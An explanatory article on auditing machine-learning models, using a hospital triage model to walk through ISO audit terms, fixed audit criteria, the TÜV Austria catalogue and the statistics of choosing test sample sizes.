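# How machine-learning models are audited and when the results are valid

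## What an audit of a machine-learning model is

An audit of a machine-learning model is a systematic, documented process in which an auditor gathers evidence about the model and judges how far it meets stated criteria. Because the model learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules that a programmer wrote, reading its code reveals little about what it will do. Auditors have to test the model, examine the records of its development and question the people who built and run it.

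Auditing machine-learning models is a young practice, and people use the word "audit" loosely. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that cover the system around a model as well as the model itself. Healthcare was the most common field, at 34.5% of the documents, compared with 12.1% for hiring. Fewer than half used the term "auditor", and most of those did not specify what position or qualifications an auditor should have.

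Governments have nonetheless begun to rely on audits. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards exist.

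### The terms, and a hospital example

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that reads each arriving patient's record and flags the patients who need urgent review by a doctor. The hospital requires the model to miss at most 5% of urgent cases. The miss rate is the share of urgent patients whom the model fails to flag.

The usual definitions come from ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the fourth edition of the standard numbered ISO 19011. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. It defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it, in order to determine how far the audit criteria are met. The other terms follow from that one:

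- Audit criteria are the requirements with which the auditor compares the evidence. They can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or a company's own policy. The hospital's 5% limit is one criterion, and it might add another: that the supplier must log every change to the model.
- Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact or other information that bears on the criteria and that somebody can verify. The model's output on past patients qualifies. A sales representative's remark that the model is very accurate does not, unless there is something behind it to check.
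- An audit finding is the result of comparing the evidence with a criterion. ISO calls a failure to meet the criterion a nonconformity; "negative finding" is the plainer name.
- The audit conclusion is the overall result, which the auditor reaches after weighing all the findings against the objectives of the audit.

An audit's conclusion depends on why the audit was requested as well as on its findings. Suppose the model stays under the 5% limit, which is a positive finding, but the supplier has kept no log of changes, which is a negative one. The missing log may be tolerable if the hospital wanted to know whether today's version is safe to switch on, but probably not if it plans to accept updates for five years. The hospital here is the audit client, the party that requests the audit, and the supplier is the auditee, the organisation whose model the auditor examines.

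ISO wrote these definitions for management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run part of its affairs. An auditor of the supplier's management system would check whether the supplier has a procedure for testing each new release and whether its staff follow it. The auditor could complete that work without learning the model's miss rate. ISO allows other uses of the guidelines if the people involved give special consideration to the competence they need and the objectives they pursue. This condition matters for a machine-learning model because an auditor who knows how to check an organisation's records may not know how to draw a fair sample of patients.

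*Conformity assessment* (2020), a companion vocabulary from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers the model itself because the object of an audit can be a product, process or service as well as a management system. Somebody must define the requirements before the audit begins. Writers on AI make the same distinction when they separate process audits from technology-oriented audits, though their labels vary. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for the technology-oriented kind and "assurance" for both kinds together, carried out as a continuing effort at improvement.

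### Benchmarks, certificates and monitoring

In a benchmark run, a tester gives the model a fixed set of test items and counts the correct answers to get a score. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is testing, which means determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure. The auditor's job is to compare the score with a requirement, because a score of 94% is neither good nor bad on its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, uses the broader term "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. The audits it proposes involve both, so a benchmark score can be evidence in an audit but is not itself an audit.

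An audit may lead to certification, which ISO/IEC define as third-party attestation, in which an independent body states that the object has been shown to fulfil the requirements. An audit with a negative finding produces no certificate but may still have been done well.

How much a certificate guarantees depends on the definition of certification. ISO/IEC note that a certificate's statement does not in itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. In *On Audit and Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe start from aviation, where certification guarantees that software will perform its function under all foreseeable conditions. They conclude that nobody can generally certify a machine-learning model in that sense, because the required mathematical proofs become unmanageable as models grow. They see an audit as the step that is feasible now. A buyer who mistakes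 a certificate in the ISO/IEC sense for one in the aviation sense will trust the model too much.

Routine monitoring also differs from an audit. Hospital staff who watch a weekly chart of how many patients the model flags will notice if the number halves, but they can't learn the miss rate from the chart because nobody has checked which of the unflagged patients were urgent. Monitoring is still useful to an auditor because it can reveal when an old conclusion has stopped applying, for example after the supplier ships an update or the hospital opens a children's ward. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit report should therefore state the conditions under which its conclusion is valid. The paper also warns of an "expectations gap" between what the public believes audits guarantee and auditors' narrower job. The statement "Version 3 missed at most 5% of urgent adult patients in last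 winter's records" is less likely to be misunderstood in this way than "The model passed its audit."

### Who conducts the audit

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee. An organisation conducts an internal (first-party) audit when it examines itself, for example through the supplier's own test team, or has someone do so on its behalf. A party with an interest in the auditee, such as the hospital or a laboratory working for it, conducts a customer (second-party) audit. Outside bodies, such as certification firms and government agencies, conduct independent (third-party) audits.

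The terms "second party" and "third party" mean different things in different literatures. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of audits under European Union law, defines second-party auditors as contractors of the developer and counts an organisation as a third party only if it has no contractual relationship with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which deals with the United States, defines the second party as the other party to a contract, for instance a public body that buys an AI product and checks it for bias. International standards also differ slightly. ISO includes government agencies among third parties, while ISO/IEC include regulators who protect consumers among second parties.

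The auditors whom the six AI companies have promised to hire would be second-party auditors under the definitions in *Addressing the regulatory gap*, since they work under contract to the developer. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, they would be first-party auditors if they act on the company's behalf and under its control, and third-party auditors if they are independent of it and have no interest as users. The ISO/IEC definitions are more useful because they focus on who controls the auditor, which payment only partly determines. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists measures that could keep a paid auditor independent, including banning auditors from selling the auditee other services, making them legally liable for false assurance, and having government select them.

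Independence from a model's supplier tends to limit access to the model. Journalists and academics who probe a model from outside are as independent as anyone can be, but may see only its public outputs. *Outsider Oversight* says such outsiders play a critical part in exposing weaknesses in AI systems, but notes that their work is not conventionally considered auditing. The audits proposed in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* require formal access to the system.

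### The stages

Whoever conducts it, the work follows much the same order, which ISO sets out for management systems and which carries over to models:

1. The audit client and the auditor settle the criteria and make sure that the time, skills and access they have are enough for the job.
2. The auditor examines the documents, such as the supplier's description of the model and the records of earlier tests.
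3. The auditor plans the work, deciding which tests to run, on which patients' records, and who will do what.
4. The audit team executes the plan, collects and verifies the evidence, and compares it with each criterion to produce findings.
5. The auditor reports the findings and the conclusion to the audit client.
6. In the follow-up, somebody checks whether the auditee has corrected whatever led to a negative finding.

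### False passes, false fails and valid results

An auditor can carry out every stage properly and still reach the wrong answer, because the requirement concerns the model's true miss rate over all the urgent patients it will ever see. Nobody can observe that rate, so the auditor measures the miss rate on some test cases and infers the true rate from it.

Suppose the true miss rate is 8%, so the model does not meet the requirement. The auditor tests it on 200 urgent cases that happen to be easy, and it misses 9. The measured rate is 4.5%, so the model passes. This is a false pass, and the hospital starts using a model that fails to flag 8 in every 100 urgent patients. Now suppose the true rate is 4%, but the 200 cases happen to be hard and the model misses 12. The measured rate is 6%, so the model fails, which is a false fail. The supplier loses a sale, and patients may be worse off too if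 the hospital's existing way of sorting them is worse than the rejected model.

JCGM (2012), a joint committee of international measurement and standards organisations, uses "consumer's risk" for the risk of accepting an item that does not conform and "producer's risk" for the risk of rejecting one that does. It also distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The hospital has set the tolerance limit at 5%, and the auditor can set a stricter acceptance limit. If that limit were 3%, the model would fail with its 9 misses in 200. But a model with a true miss rate of 4%, which the hospital ought to accept, would usually fail too. For a given quality of measurement, moving the acceptance limit lowers one risk and raises the other, and JCGM treats the choice between them as a business or policy decision that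 depends on the consequences. A hospital that is more worried about missed emergencies than about rejecting a good model will choose the stricter limit.

This reasoning holds only under the two assumptions behind the procedures in JCGM: the quantity is defined in enough detail to have essentially a single true value, and the measurements have already been corrected for every known significant systematic error. These assumptions are reasonable for a gauge block or a grocery scale, two of the committee's examples, but satisfying them is often the hardest part of auditing a machine-learning model. The validity of any audit result therefore depends on two corresponding conditions.

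A specification states what the model must do, for whom, under what conditions and how well, and it must cover what matters. The hospital's specification leaves out too much. A model that flags every patient would miss no urgent case and pass the audit, but it would help nobody. The audit would be right to pass it, because the fault is in the requirement. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe apply two software engineering terms to this distinction in machine learning. Verification checks whether the developers are building the product correctly, and validation checks whether they are building the correct product. Mistakes in the requirement often begin well before the audit. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, guidance from the National Audit Office, the United Kingdom's public spending watchdog, warns that the people who own a model may never tell its developers what they require, and that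 the resulting models can raise costs and slow down routine tasks.

A specification can also leave out the outcome people care about. The hospital wants doctors to see urgent patients in time, and a flag on a screen nobody watches does not achieve that. In aerospace, according to Davis and colleagues, system-level faults call for testing the whole system. They found many AI audits that measured only the model but reported results for the whole system, including an audit of software for classifying melanoma.

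The inputs to an audit, meaning everything the auditor works from, must also be sound. They are the test cases, the reference labels (the answers treated as correct), the scoring program, the documents, the access and the version of the model supplied. If the reference labels come from old triage notes, and the nurses who wrote them overlooked some urgent patients, the audit will not count it as an error when the model overlooks the same patients. With a larger sample labeled the same way, the audit would still measure how well the model agrees with the notes rather than how well it identifies urgent patients, only more precisely.

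People who work on audits disagree about which of these dangers to guard against first because they hold three different views of what an audit is. On the first view, an audit is a check against fixed criteria, in which the auditor compares evidence with requirements written beforehand. On the second, it is a statistical test, in which the auditor reasons from a sample of patients to patients the model has not yet been used on, and keeps the chances of a false pass and a false fail within chosen bounds. On the third, it is an open investigation, in which the auditor searches for harmful failures that the hospital never thought to write a criterion about.

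## Auditing against fixed criteria

People who see an audit as a check against fixed criteria want everyone involved to know the requirements before the auditor collects any evidence. The main advantage is that other people can use and test the result. If the hospital doubts its auditor, it can hire another to apply the same criteria to the same model. ISO says its auditing principles should enable auditors who work independently to "reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances". The hospital can also compare suppliers, because all their models must meet the same 5% limit. A supplier can dispute a negative finding by showing that the auditor misread the criterion or miscounted the evidence, which would be difficult if the auditor had reported only a general impression that the model was unsafe.

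Fixing the criteria early also stops people with a stake in the result from changing them to suit themselves. If a model misses 6% of urgent cases, its supplier can't argue afterwards that the limit should have been 7%, and a hospital that has found a cheaper product can't insist on 2%.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* argues that a standard procedure makes it easier to audit algorithms consistently, since many organisations run dozens or even hundreds of them. It also says that an audit ends in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, that a buyer or regulator can act on, whereas a risk assessment typically produces an open-ended list of risks.

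These benefits depend on how well the criteria are written. Under the framework, criteria must allow auditors to form an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can obtain. The framework also refers to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts, under which suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The criterion "The model should be safe for patients" is relevant, but two careful auditors could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

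### From a broad aim to a checkable requirement

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has worked with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019 on a catalogue for auditing machine-learning models. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with about 200 requirements in three chapters: secure software development, functional requirements (covering the data and the model), and ethics and data protection.

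Each published entry pairs a requirement with the proof that the auditor needs. For example, to meet the aim that a model should work on new cases, the developers must set aside a test set, separate from the data they use to train and tune the model, and measure performance on it only after development has finished. The auditor needs proof that the test set is representative, that nobody used it during development, that the developers measured performance afterwards, and that the result meets the minimum performance requirement. An auditor can look for this proof in files, dates and results.

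The auditee has to prove more when a failure could cause more harm. The catalogue has four criticality levels, from level 1, where no living being is at risk, to level 4, where many could die. A model must meet every requirement at its own level and at the levels below. At level 2, for example, the developers must test the model successfully on entirely new data under safe and realistic conditions, and from level 3 upwards an independent third party must supervise that test. The hospital's model would belong at level 3 at least, because a patient could die if it failed to flag an emergency. TÜV Austria could not have certified it under the 2021 version of the catalogue, which applied only to levels 1 and 2.

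*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the catalogue, which its authors align with the EU AI Act. They stress that the catalogue is not an accredited scheme and does not replace the assessment that the Act requires. The functional chapter now has separate sections on quantitative testing and on the "application domain", meaning the situations in which people will use the model. The auditee must define this domain by specifying the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the input data, and the procedure for drawing test cases. With all three, an outsider could repeat the test. The auditee also derives minimum performance requirements from the business purpose, legal duties and a risk analysis.

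People may read even a careful definition differently. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on how an "average informed user" would understand the definition, much as product liability law relies on an average consumer. Fixed criteria can therefore reduce disagreement between auditors but not remove it.

The catalogue also falls short of the ideal that everyone can see the criteria. Auditees receive the requirements with explanations, but the auditors keep the full document, which contains further proof requirements and notes. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) point out in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* that other auditors therefore cannot use it directly to certify a model. This weakens the claim that audits are repeatable, since a hospital that doubted a certificate could not have another firm redo the full audit.

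The hospital can use the same method on its own broad aim, that the model should be safe for patients. It plans to use the model only for adults who arrive at the emergency department, so the criteria should cover them and nobody else. The model will have to work with the little that staff know soon after a patient arrives, so the auditor must not give it blood results that came back two hours later. "Urgent" needs a definition that does not depend on the model or on the old triage notes. The hospital also needs a limit on the number of flags, because otherwise a model could pass by flagging everyone. It ends up with three criteria:

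1. Version 3 of the model, given the patient's record as it stood 15 minutes after arrival, fails to flag at most 5% of urgent adults. An adult is urgent if two senior doctors, working separately and without seeing the model's output, judge that a doctor should have seen the patient within 30 minutes. If they disagree, a third doctor decides.
2. The model flags at most 25% of all adults who arrive.
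3. The supplier logs every change to the model, with the date, the reason and the test results.

The hospital and the auditor can now list the evidence they need. The last row comes from TÜV Austria's requirement about test sets.

| What the auditor must establish | Evidence | How the auditor verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Misses at most 5% of urgent adults | Model output and doctors' judgements for a random sample of arrivals | Draws the sample, runs the model and calculates the rate independently of the supplier |
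| Flags at most 25% of adults | Model output for the same sample | Counts the flags in the raw output |
| Every change is in the log | Change log and the list of releases in the supplier's code repository | Matches each release to a log entry and interviews the release manager |
| The test patients are new to the model | Inventory of training data, with dates | Compares the dates and checks for patients who appear in both sets |

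### Feasibility and resources

Clause 6 of ISO 19011 sets out the stages of an audit. The May 2026 edition does not fundamentally change the process, according to *ISO 19011:2026 Is Here*, an article by the training and certification company TRECCERT.

After contacting the auditee, the auditor decides whether the audit is feasible, meaning that the team could reach a sound conclusion with the people, time, computing and access available. The auditor bases this decision on the client's request, the draft criteria and the access the supplier offers, and then agrees to the audit, narrows it or refuses it.

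For the hospital, the scarcest resource is doctors' time. Suppose the team wants about 200 urgent cases, a number that depends on how much risk of error the hospital will accept. If one adult in ten is urgent, two doctors must each judge about 2,000 records, which takes each of them 100 hours at three minutes a record. If the hospital can spare only 50 hours of each doctor's time, the team will find about 100 urgent cases, and the auditor should warn the hospital now that the conclusion will be weaker.

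Audits with a large catalogue can take a long time even when the model is small. Autischer and colleagues applied a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to an emotion-recognition model with only about 15,600 adjustable parameters. They found that the catalogue gave the evaluation a clear structure but was cumbersome and time-consuming. To keep the work manageable, they examined two of its six risk areas, reliability and fairness.

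Running the hospital's model on 2,000 records should take little computing, but other checks can take much more. Winter and colleagues require a model's development to be reproducible. An auditor who retrained the model to confirm this might need about as much computing as the supplier used. Inspecting the training records takes less computing, but the auditor has to trust that they are accurate.

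Access determines which criteria the auditor can assess. For the first two, the auditor has to run Version 3 on patients' records, preferably on the hospital's own server. Winter and colleagues warn that the same model can behave slightly differently on different systems, so the auditor should test the installation the hospital will use. For the third criterion, the auditor needs to see the supplier's code repository, because a log alone doesn't show which entries are missing. If the supplier refuses, the hospital should know before it pays for the audit.

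The team also needs both subject knowledge and audit skills. ISO distinguishes between auditors and technical experts, who contribute specialist knowledge but do not act as auditors. An emergency doctor can therefore judge which patients were urgent without helping decide whether the model passes. The *Framework* paper calls for auditors who combine expertise in the subject with training in audit procedure and quality control, and reports that auditors now learn largely on the job. A good statistician with no audit training might calculate the miss rate correctly but fail to ask whether the supplier chose the records.

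### Document review, plan and assignment of work

In the document review, the auditor reads the supplier's description of the model, its earlier test reports, the inventory of training data and the change log. The auditor decides what these documents establish and lists what the team still has to test or ask. The hospital's auditor might find, for example, that the supplier reports a miss rate of 2% but counted only patients who went to intensive care as urgent. The report may be accurate, but it is not evidence that the model meets the hospital's first criterion.

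TÜV Austria asks developers to look for such gaps themselves before the auditors arrive. Autischer and colleagues examined a model for which nobody could fill them. It was part of an art installation in which a film changed according to the viewer's facial expression, and no development team maintained it any more. Its former developers answered some questions, but the documents didn't specify which trained model the installation used or which emotions it recognised, so the researchers had to assume both. In an ordinary audit, the supplier could probably have provided this information.

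The auditor then writes the audit plan, which ISO defines as a description of the activities and arrangements for an audit. The criteria and the list of gaps go into it, and the auditor decides which tests to run, on which records and by when. The plan should also contain rules for awkward cases. If the model crashes on some records, for instance, somebody has to decide whether these count as misses. If the team waits until it has seen the results, it may be tempted to choose the rule that gives the answer it wants. A one-page plan for the hospital could look like this:

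| Item | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Client and auditee | The hospital; the model's supplier |
| Objective | Decide whether to switch on Version 3 for adult emergency patients |
| Scope | Version 3 as installed at the hospital; adults who arrived between December and February; no children |
| Criteria | Miss rate, share of patients flagged, change log |
| Sample | 2,000 arrivals, which the auditor draws at random |
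| Rule for passing | At most 3% of urgent cases missed in the sample, a stricter limit than 5% to allow for measurement error; at most 25% of patients flagged; no release missing from the log |
| Awkward cases | An urgent patient for whom the model gives no output counts as a miss |
| Team | Lead auditor, data scientist, three senior doctors as technical experts |
| Access | Patients' records on the hospital's network only; the supplier's repository by shared screen |
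| Week 1 | Opening meeting, sampling, check that the test patients are new to the model |
| Weeks 2 to 6 | Doctors judge the records; lead auditor interviews the supplier's staff and checks the log |
| Week 7 | Data scientist runs the model and calculates the rates |
| Week 8 | Closing meeting and report to the hospital |

The lead auditor assigns the tasks in the plan according to the team members' skills. Each member receives the forms or instructions for their task. Some tasks must stay separate. The doctors must not see the model's output, because they might be inclined to agree with it, and the data scientist should not be able to change the doctors' judgements.

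Other tasks depend on each other, as the *Framework* paper illustrates with an audit of hiring software. An auditor who reads the risk assessment may learn that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. The colleague who checks how often the software selects people from each group needs to know this, because appearing on the second page may amount to a rejection.

### Collecting and verifying information

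The team now carries out the plan. It starts with raw information, such as patients' records, model output, log entries and interview answers, and decides what can serve as audit evidence. ISO advises that evidence should generally come from samples, because an audit has limited time and resources.

In the TÜV Austria procedure, auditors interview the people responsible for each process and then inspect technical records such as test reports, meeting logs and measurement results. They can then compare the interview answers with these records. For example, if the supplier's release manager says the team tests every update for a week, the auditor can check whether the test reports are dated a week apart.

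Auditors can now do much of this remotely. Quality Austria (2026), a certification body, lists expanded guidance on remote and hybrid audits among the main changes in the new edition of ISO 19011. For example, the hospital's auditor could inspect the supplier's code repository over a shared screen. But the auditor should choose which releases to open, because the supplier's staff control the screen and might otherwise show only the tidy ones.

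Suppose the doctors find 204 urgent patients among the 2,000. The data scientist confirms that the model on the hospital's server is Version 3, then runs it. The model misses 3 of the 204 urgent patients and flags 430 patients in all. The lead auditor counts 14 releases in the repository but only 12 entries in the log.

### Findings, conclusion, report and follow-up

The team compares these results with the criteria to produce the findings. The measured miss rate is 1.5% and the model flagged 21.5% of patients, so both performance findings are positive. The finding on the log is negative because two entries are missing. TÜV Austria's auditors classify negative findings as substantial or non-substantial. This one might be non-substantial if the unlogged releases only changed the colour of a button, but not if they changed which patients the model flags.

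When the evidence is inconclusive, financial auditors can issue a disclaimer of opinion, stating that they give no opinion and explaining why. According to the *Framework* paper, AI auditors have no widely adopted set of outcomes like this. An auditor who could not access the supplier's repository should still write "not determined" rather than "pass" or "fail".

The conclusion must answer the client's question, which for the hospital is whether to switch on Version 3. The team might conclude that Version 3 meets the performance criteria for adults, but that the hospital shouldn't accept any updates until the supplier can account for every release. The supplier hears the findings at the closing meeting and can respond, perhaps by producing a record of the two releases that the auditor had not seen.

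The report goes to the hospital, so the auditor has to decide what the hospital needs to judge the conclusion. TÜV Austria's reports contain the positive and negative findings and explain what the auditors checked and how. ISO adds that auditors should report significant obstacles and any unresolved disagreement with the auditee. If the supplier insists that the two missing releases were too minor to log, the auditor should include that in the report so the hospital can form its own view.

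In the follow-up, the auditor reviews the supplier's account of its corrections and decides whether to close the negative finding. Adding the two missing entries would repair the log but not fix whatever allowed staff to skip them, so the auditor could also examine the next few releases. TÜV Austria's certificate lasts three years, and it carries out a monitoring audit every year and after major changes. Under the 2021 procedure, any change to a certified model requires another audit, usually shorter than the original.

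### The criterion audit

The hospital's auditor runs the tests, but an auditee can also run them and submit the results. The *Framework* paper calls the first method "direct assessment" and the second "indirect verification". Its own procedure, the criterion audit, is based on indirect verification. In a criterion audit, an auditor independent of the auditee determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another set of rules.

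The auditor first learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews. The auditee then submits documents as evidence for each criterion. The auditor reads them, asks for more if necessary, and forms a preliminary opinion on whether the evidence, if true, would satisfy the criterion.

Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for instance by examining official communication logs or watching the auditee's staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then forms a final opinion and writes a report, which must state at least whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. The auditee may review the report for factual errors and important omissions before the auditor publishes it. A certificate then records the outcome.

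The paper applies this procedure to New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for which it sets out 14 criteria. Eight concern the statistical analysis of bias, three concern governance and three concern risk assessment. Each criterion has fairly specific requirements. On governance, for instance, the auditee must show that the person or committee responsible for bias has influence over changes to the product, which a job title alone would not show.

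The paper argues that indirect verification is more efficient when the auditee already has an internal audit team. It may also make the auditor more impartial, since auditors who run the tests themselves have to judge their own work. But it leaves the auditee, which benefits from passing, in control of the tests. The hospital's supplier could test five samples of patients and submit the best result, and an auditor who watched its staff repeat that calculation would not discover the other four. The paper accepts that direct assessment may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. The hospital could have an independent laboratory run the tests and an auditor check the laboratory's work, so that the supplier doesn't control the tests and the auditor doesn't judge its own work.

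Published criteria don't prevent auditors from being lenient either. The paper warns of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to pass them, and notes that little stops auditors from making their audits easy to win clients. Its six authors work for a company that sells such audits, so they have an interest in the method's success but also first-hand knowledge of this pressure.

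### Complete paperwork and a bad model

Critics of fixed criteria object that an auditor who checks only paperwork will pass a model that misses 8% of urgent patients if the supplier's documents, such as its risk assessment and change log, are complete.

The catalogues give some support to this objection. Winter and colleagues write that it is often more constructive to check that a process exists than to verify that it is correct. One of the 14 hiring criteria uses the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If the ratio is below 0.8, the auditee has to justify the disadvantage. The software could therefore select one group half as often as the most favoured group and still satisfy the criterion, if the auditor accepts the justification.

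Incomplete documentation can also prevent a model that works from passing an audit criterion. Autischer and colleagues judged that the emotion-recognition model performed well enough within its defined scope, but they could not give it a positive result for reliability because the documentation was incomplete and nobody had tested the model's robustness. The fairness problem was more serious, since the developers had not defined any fairness measures or sufficiently analysed possible bias.

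Defenders can reply that fixed criteria can cover performance as well as paperwork. "Misses at most 5% of urgent adults" is as fixed as "logs every change", and an auditor can test it directly. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) takes this position and makes tests of the finished model central to any assessment. It describes the TÜV Austria certificate as the only one then on the market that covered the quality of the final product as well as its development.

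Experience with the catalogue suggests that such audits find faults in models and in how developers test them. Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from their audits. Some developers had used filters to imitate difficult operating conditions instead of collecting real images, so they never tested the model under those conditions. Others had put images from the same video into both the training data and the test data, or had ignored signs of systematic failure in unusual cases because the overall score looked good enough. An auditor who checked only that a test report existed would have missed all of these mistakes. However, the paper doesn't report how many audits the company carried out or how many bad models passed, so a buyer can't judge from it how reliable the method is.

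A performance criterion must also measure something useful. Winter and colleagues give the example of 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. A model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate but finds none of the ill patients. The catalogue therefore has an expert check whether the client's minimum performance requirements make sense for the task, as well as whether the evidence meets them.

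The reply is convincing as long as at least one criterion concerns the model's performance and someone other than the supplier tests it. The hospital still needs the paperwork, because a test of Version 3 doesn't show how carefully the supplier will prepare Version 4. But the two kinds of criteria call for different reasoning. The auditor can compare all 14 releases with the log and be certain that two are missing, but can't be certain of the miss rate, because it is estimated from a sample.

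## Auditing as a statistical test

People who see an audit as a statistical test hold that auditors can justify a claim about how many urgent patients the model will miss next winter only by testing it on a random sample from the conditions in which the hospital will use it.

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper on the European Union's draft AI Act, Bernhard Nessler, Sepp Hochreiter and Thomas Doms argue that finding out how often a model fails requires running the finished model on new cases and counting the failures. Researchers measure a drug's efficacy in a similar way, with a randomised study. Nobody can predict from the training process how a deep learning model with millions of parameters will behave, because a slight change in the training settings can produce a very different model. Such a model may handle three or four inputs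 correctly and fail on another that lies among them. Careful developers and good training data make failures less likely, but they don't reveal the failure rate.

The sample has to be random because the result depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its maker sells it in Germany with a promise of 90% accuracy. One tester measures 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, while another measures 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. The first would pass the system and the second would fail it, although both counted correctly. With dogs and cats in the German ratio of about three to four, the accuracy is 90.7%.

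### Three conditions

Nessler and colleagues set three conditions for a valid test: a precisely defined application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a test on independent random samples from that domain.

Nobody can write down the probability of every patient who might arrive, so the domain has to be defined by a procedure for drawing random cases, like the one TÜV Austria's catalogue requires. Informed outsiders should all understand this procedure in the same way. "List every adult who arrived between December and February and let a random number generator pick 2,000" would meet this condition. "Choose 2,000 typical patients" would not, because two auditors would choose differently.

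The minimum performance comes from a risk analysis. Nessler and colleagues treat the likelihood of a failure as a target, whereas analysts in ordinary engineering usually treat it as given. The people responsible decide how often they can tolerate each kind of failure, and the developers must build a model that fails no more often than that. If 100 urgent adults arrive each week, the hospital's 5% limit allows five misses a week. Before accepting this limit, the hospital should ask how many of the five a nurse would notice in time.

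Independence means that no information about the test cases has reached the training process, even through an engineer's memory. The paper therefore recommends that auditors draw the cases after training has finished. It rejects fixed test sets for certification because nobody could rule out that developers had learned something about them. It also argues against rules that require representative training data, because a model trained on such data can still treat groups unequally. Developers may use any training data as long as the finished model passes. The test cases should also be independent of each other, since 59 visits by 20 patients contain less information than single visits by 59 patients.

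The paper criticised the draft AI Act for demanding a great deal of documentation without setting a testable level of quality. It called the phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless for test data not drawn at random from a defined distribution. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Position Paper EU AI ACT* (2023) cites this work and warns that different testing organisations could reach different assessments under the draft's definition. TÜV AUSTRIA has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells certificates that rest on such tests, and Doms worked there. But the ambiguity was real, and a year after the Act came into force, Schweighofer and colleagues still found no exact definition of representativeness for the complex data that machine-learning models use.

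### How many patients the auditor needs

Suppose the auditor wants to show that the model misses fewer than 5% of urgent adults, and decides to pass it only if it misses none in the sample. A model with a true miss rate of 5% gets *n* independent urgent cases right with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.048 for 59 cases. A model that misses 5% or more of urgent adults therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing with a sample of 59. If the model misses none of the 59, the auditor can reject a miss rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence.

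This 95% confidence means that the plan will pass at most one in twenty of the models that ought to fail. It does not mean that a model that passed has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many bad models suppliers submit.

The plan is cheap but harsh on good models. A model with a true miss rate of 1% is five times better than the hospital requires, yet it has only a 55% chance of getting 59 cases in a row right. It fails the other 45% of the time. The auditor can reduce these false fails by taking a larger sample and allowing some misses. Each plan in this table keeps the chance of passing a model with a true miss rate of 5% just below 5%:

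| Urgent cases in the sample | Misses allowed | Chance of failing a model that misses 1% | Chance of failing a model that misses 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 45% | 70% |
| 93 | 1 | 24% | 56% |
| 181 | 4 | 4% | 30% |
| 336 | 10 | under 1% | 8% |

One adult in ten is urgent, so each doctor has to judge about ten records for every urgent case in the sample. That takes about 30 hours under the plan with 59 cases and about 90 under the plan with 181. The hospital pays for the extra hours, but the supplier of a good model gets much of the benefit, so the two have reason to negotiate the sample size before the audit.

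Wiesbrock gives an approximate formula for the number of cases:

n ≥ [a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

Here *q* is the limit and *p* is the true failure rate of a model that ought to pass. The values of *a* and *b* depend on the risks of a false fail and a false pass that the client will accept, and each is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With a limit of 5% and a true rate of 1%, the formula gives 171 urgent cases, close to the 181 in the table. With a true rate of 2.5%, it gives 606, which would take each doctor about 300 hours. The number rises steeply as the true rate approaches the limit because the formula divides by the square of the gap between them.

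Papers differ in what they mean by a type I error. Wiesbrock uses the term for rejecting a model that is good enough, whereas Schweighofer and colleagues use it for approving one that is not.

The hospital's plan allowed the model to miss up to 3% of the urgent cases in the sample, or six of 204. A model with a true miss rate of 5% would miss six or fewer about 11% of the time. To keep the risk of passing such a model below 5%, an auditor could allow only four misses. Version 3 missed three, so it passes under either rule, and the auditor can state with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below about 3.8%. The limit on flags was easier to test because all 2,000 patients counted towards it. A model with a true flag rate of 25% of adults would flag 430 or fewer in less than one sample in a thousand.

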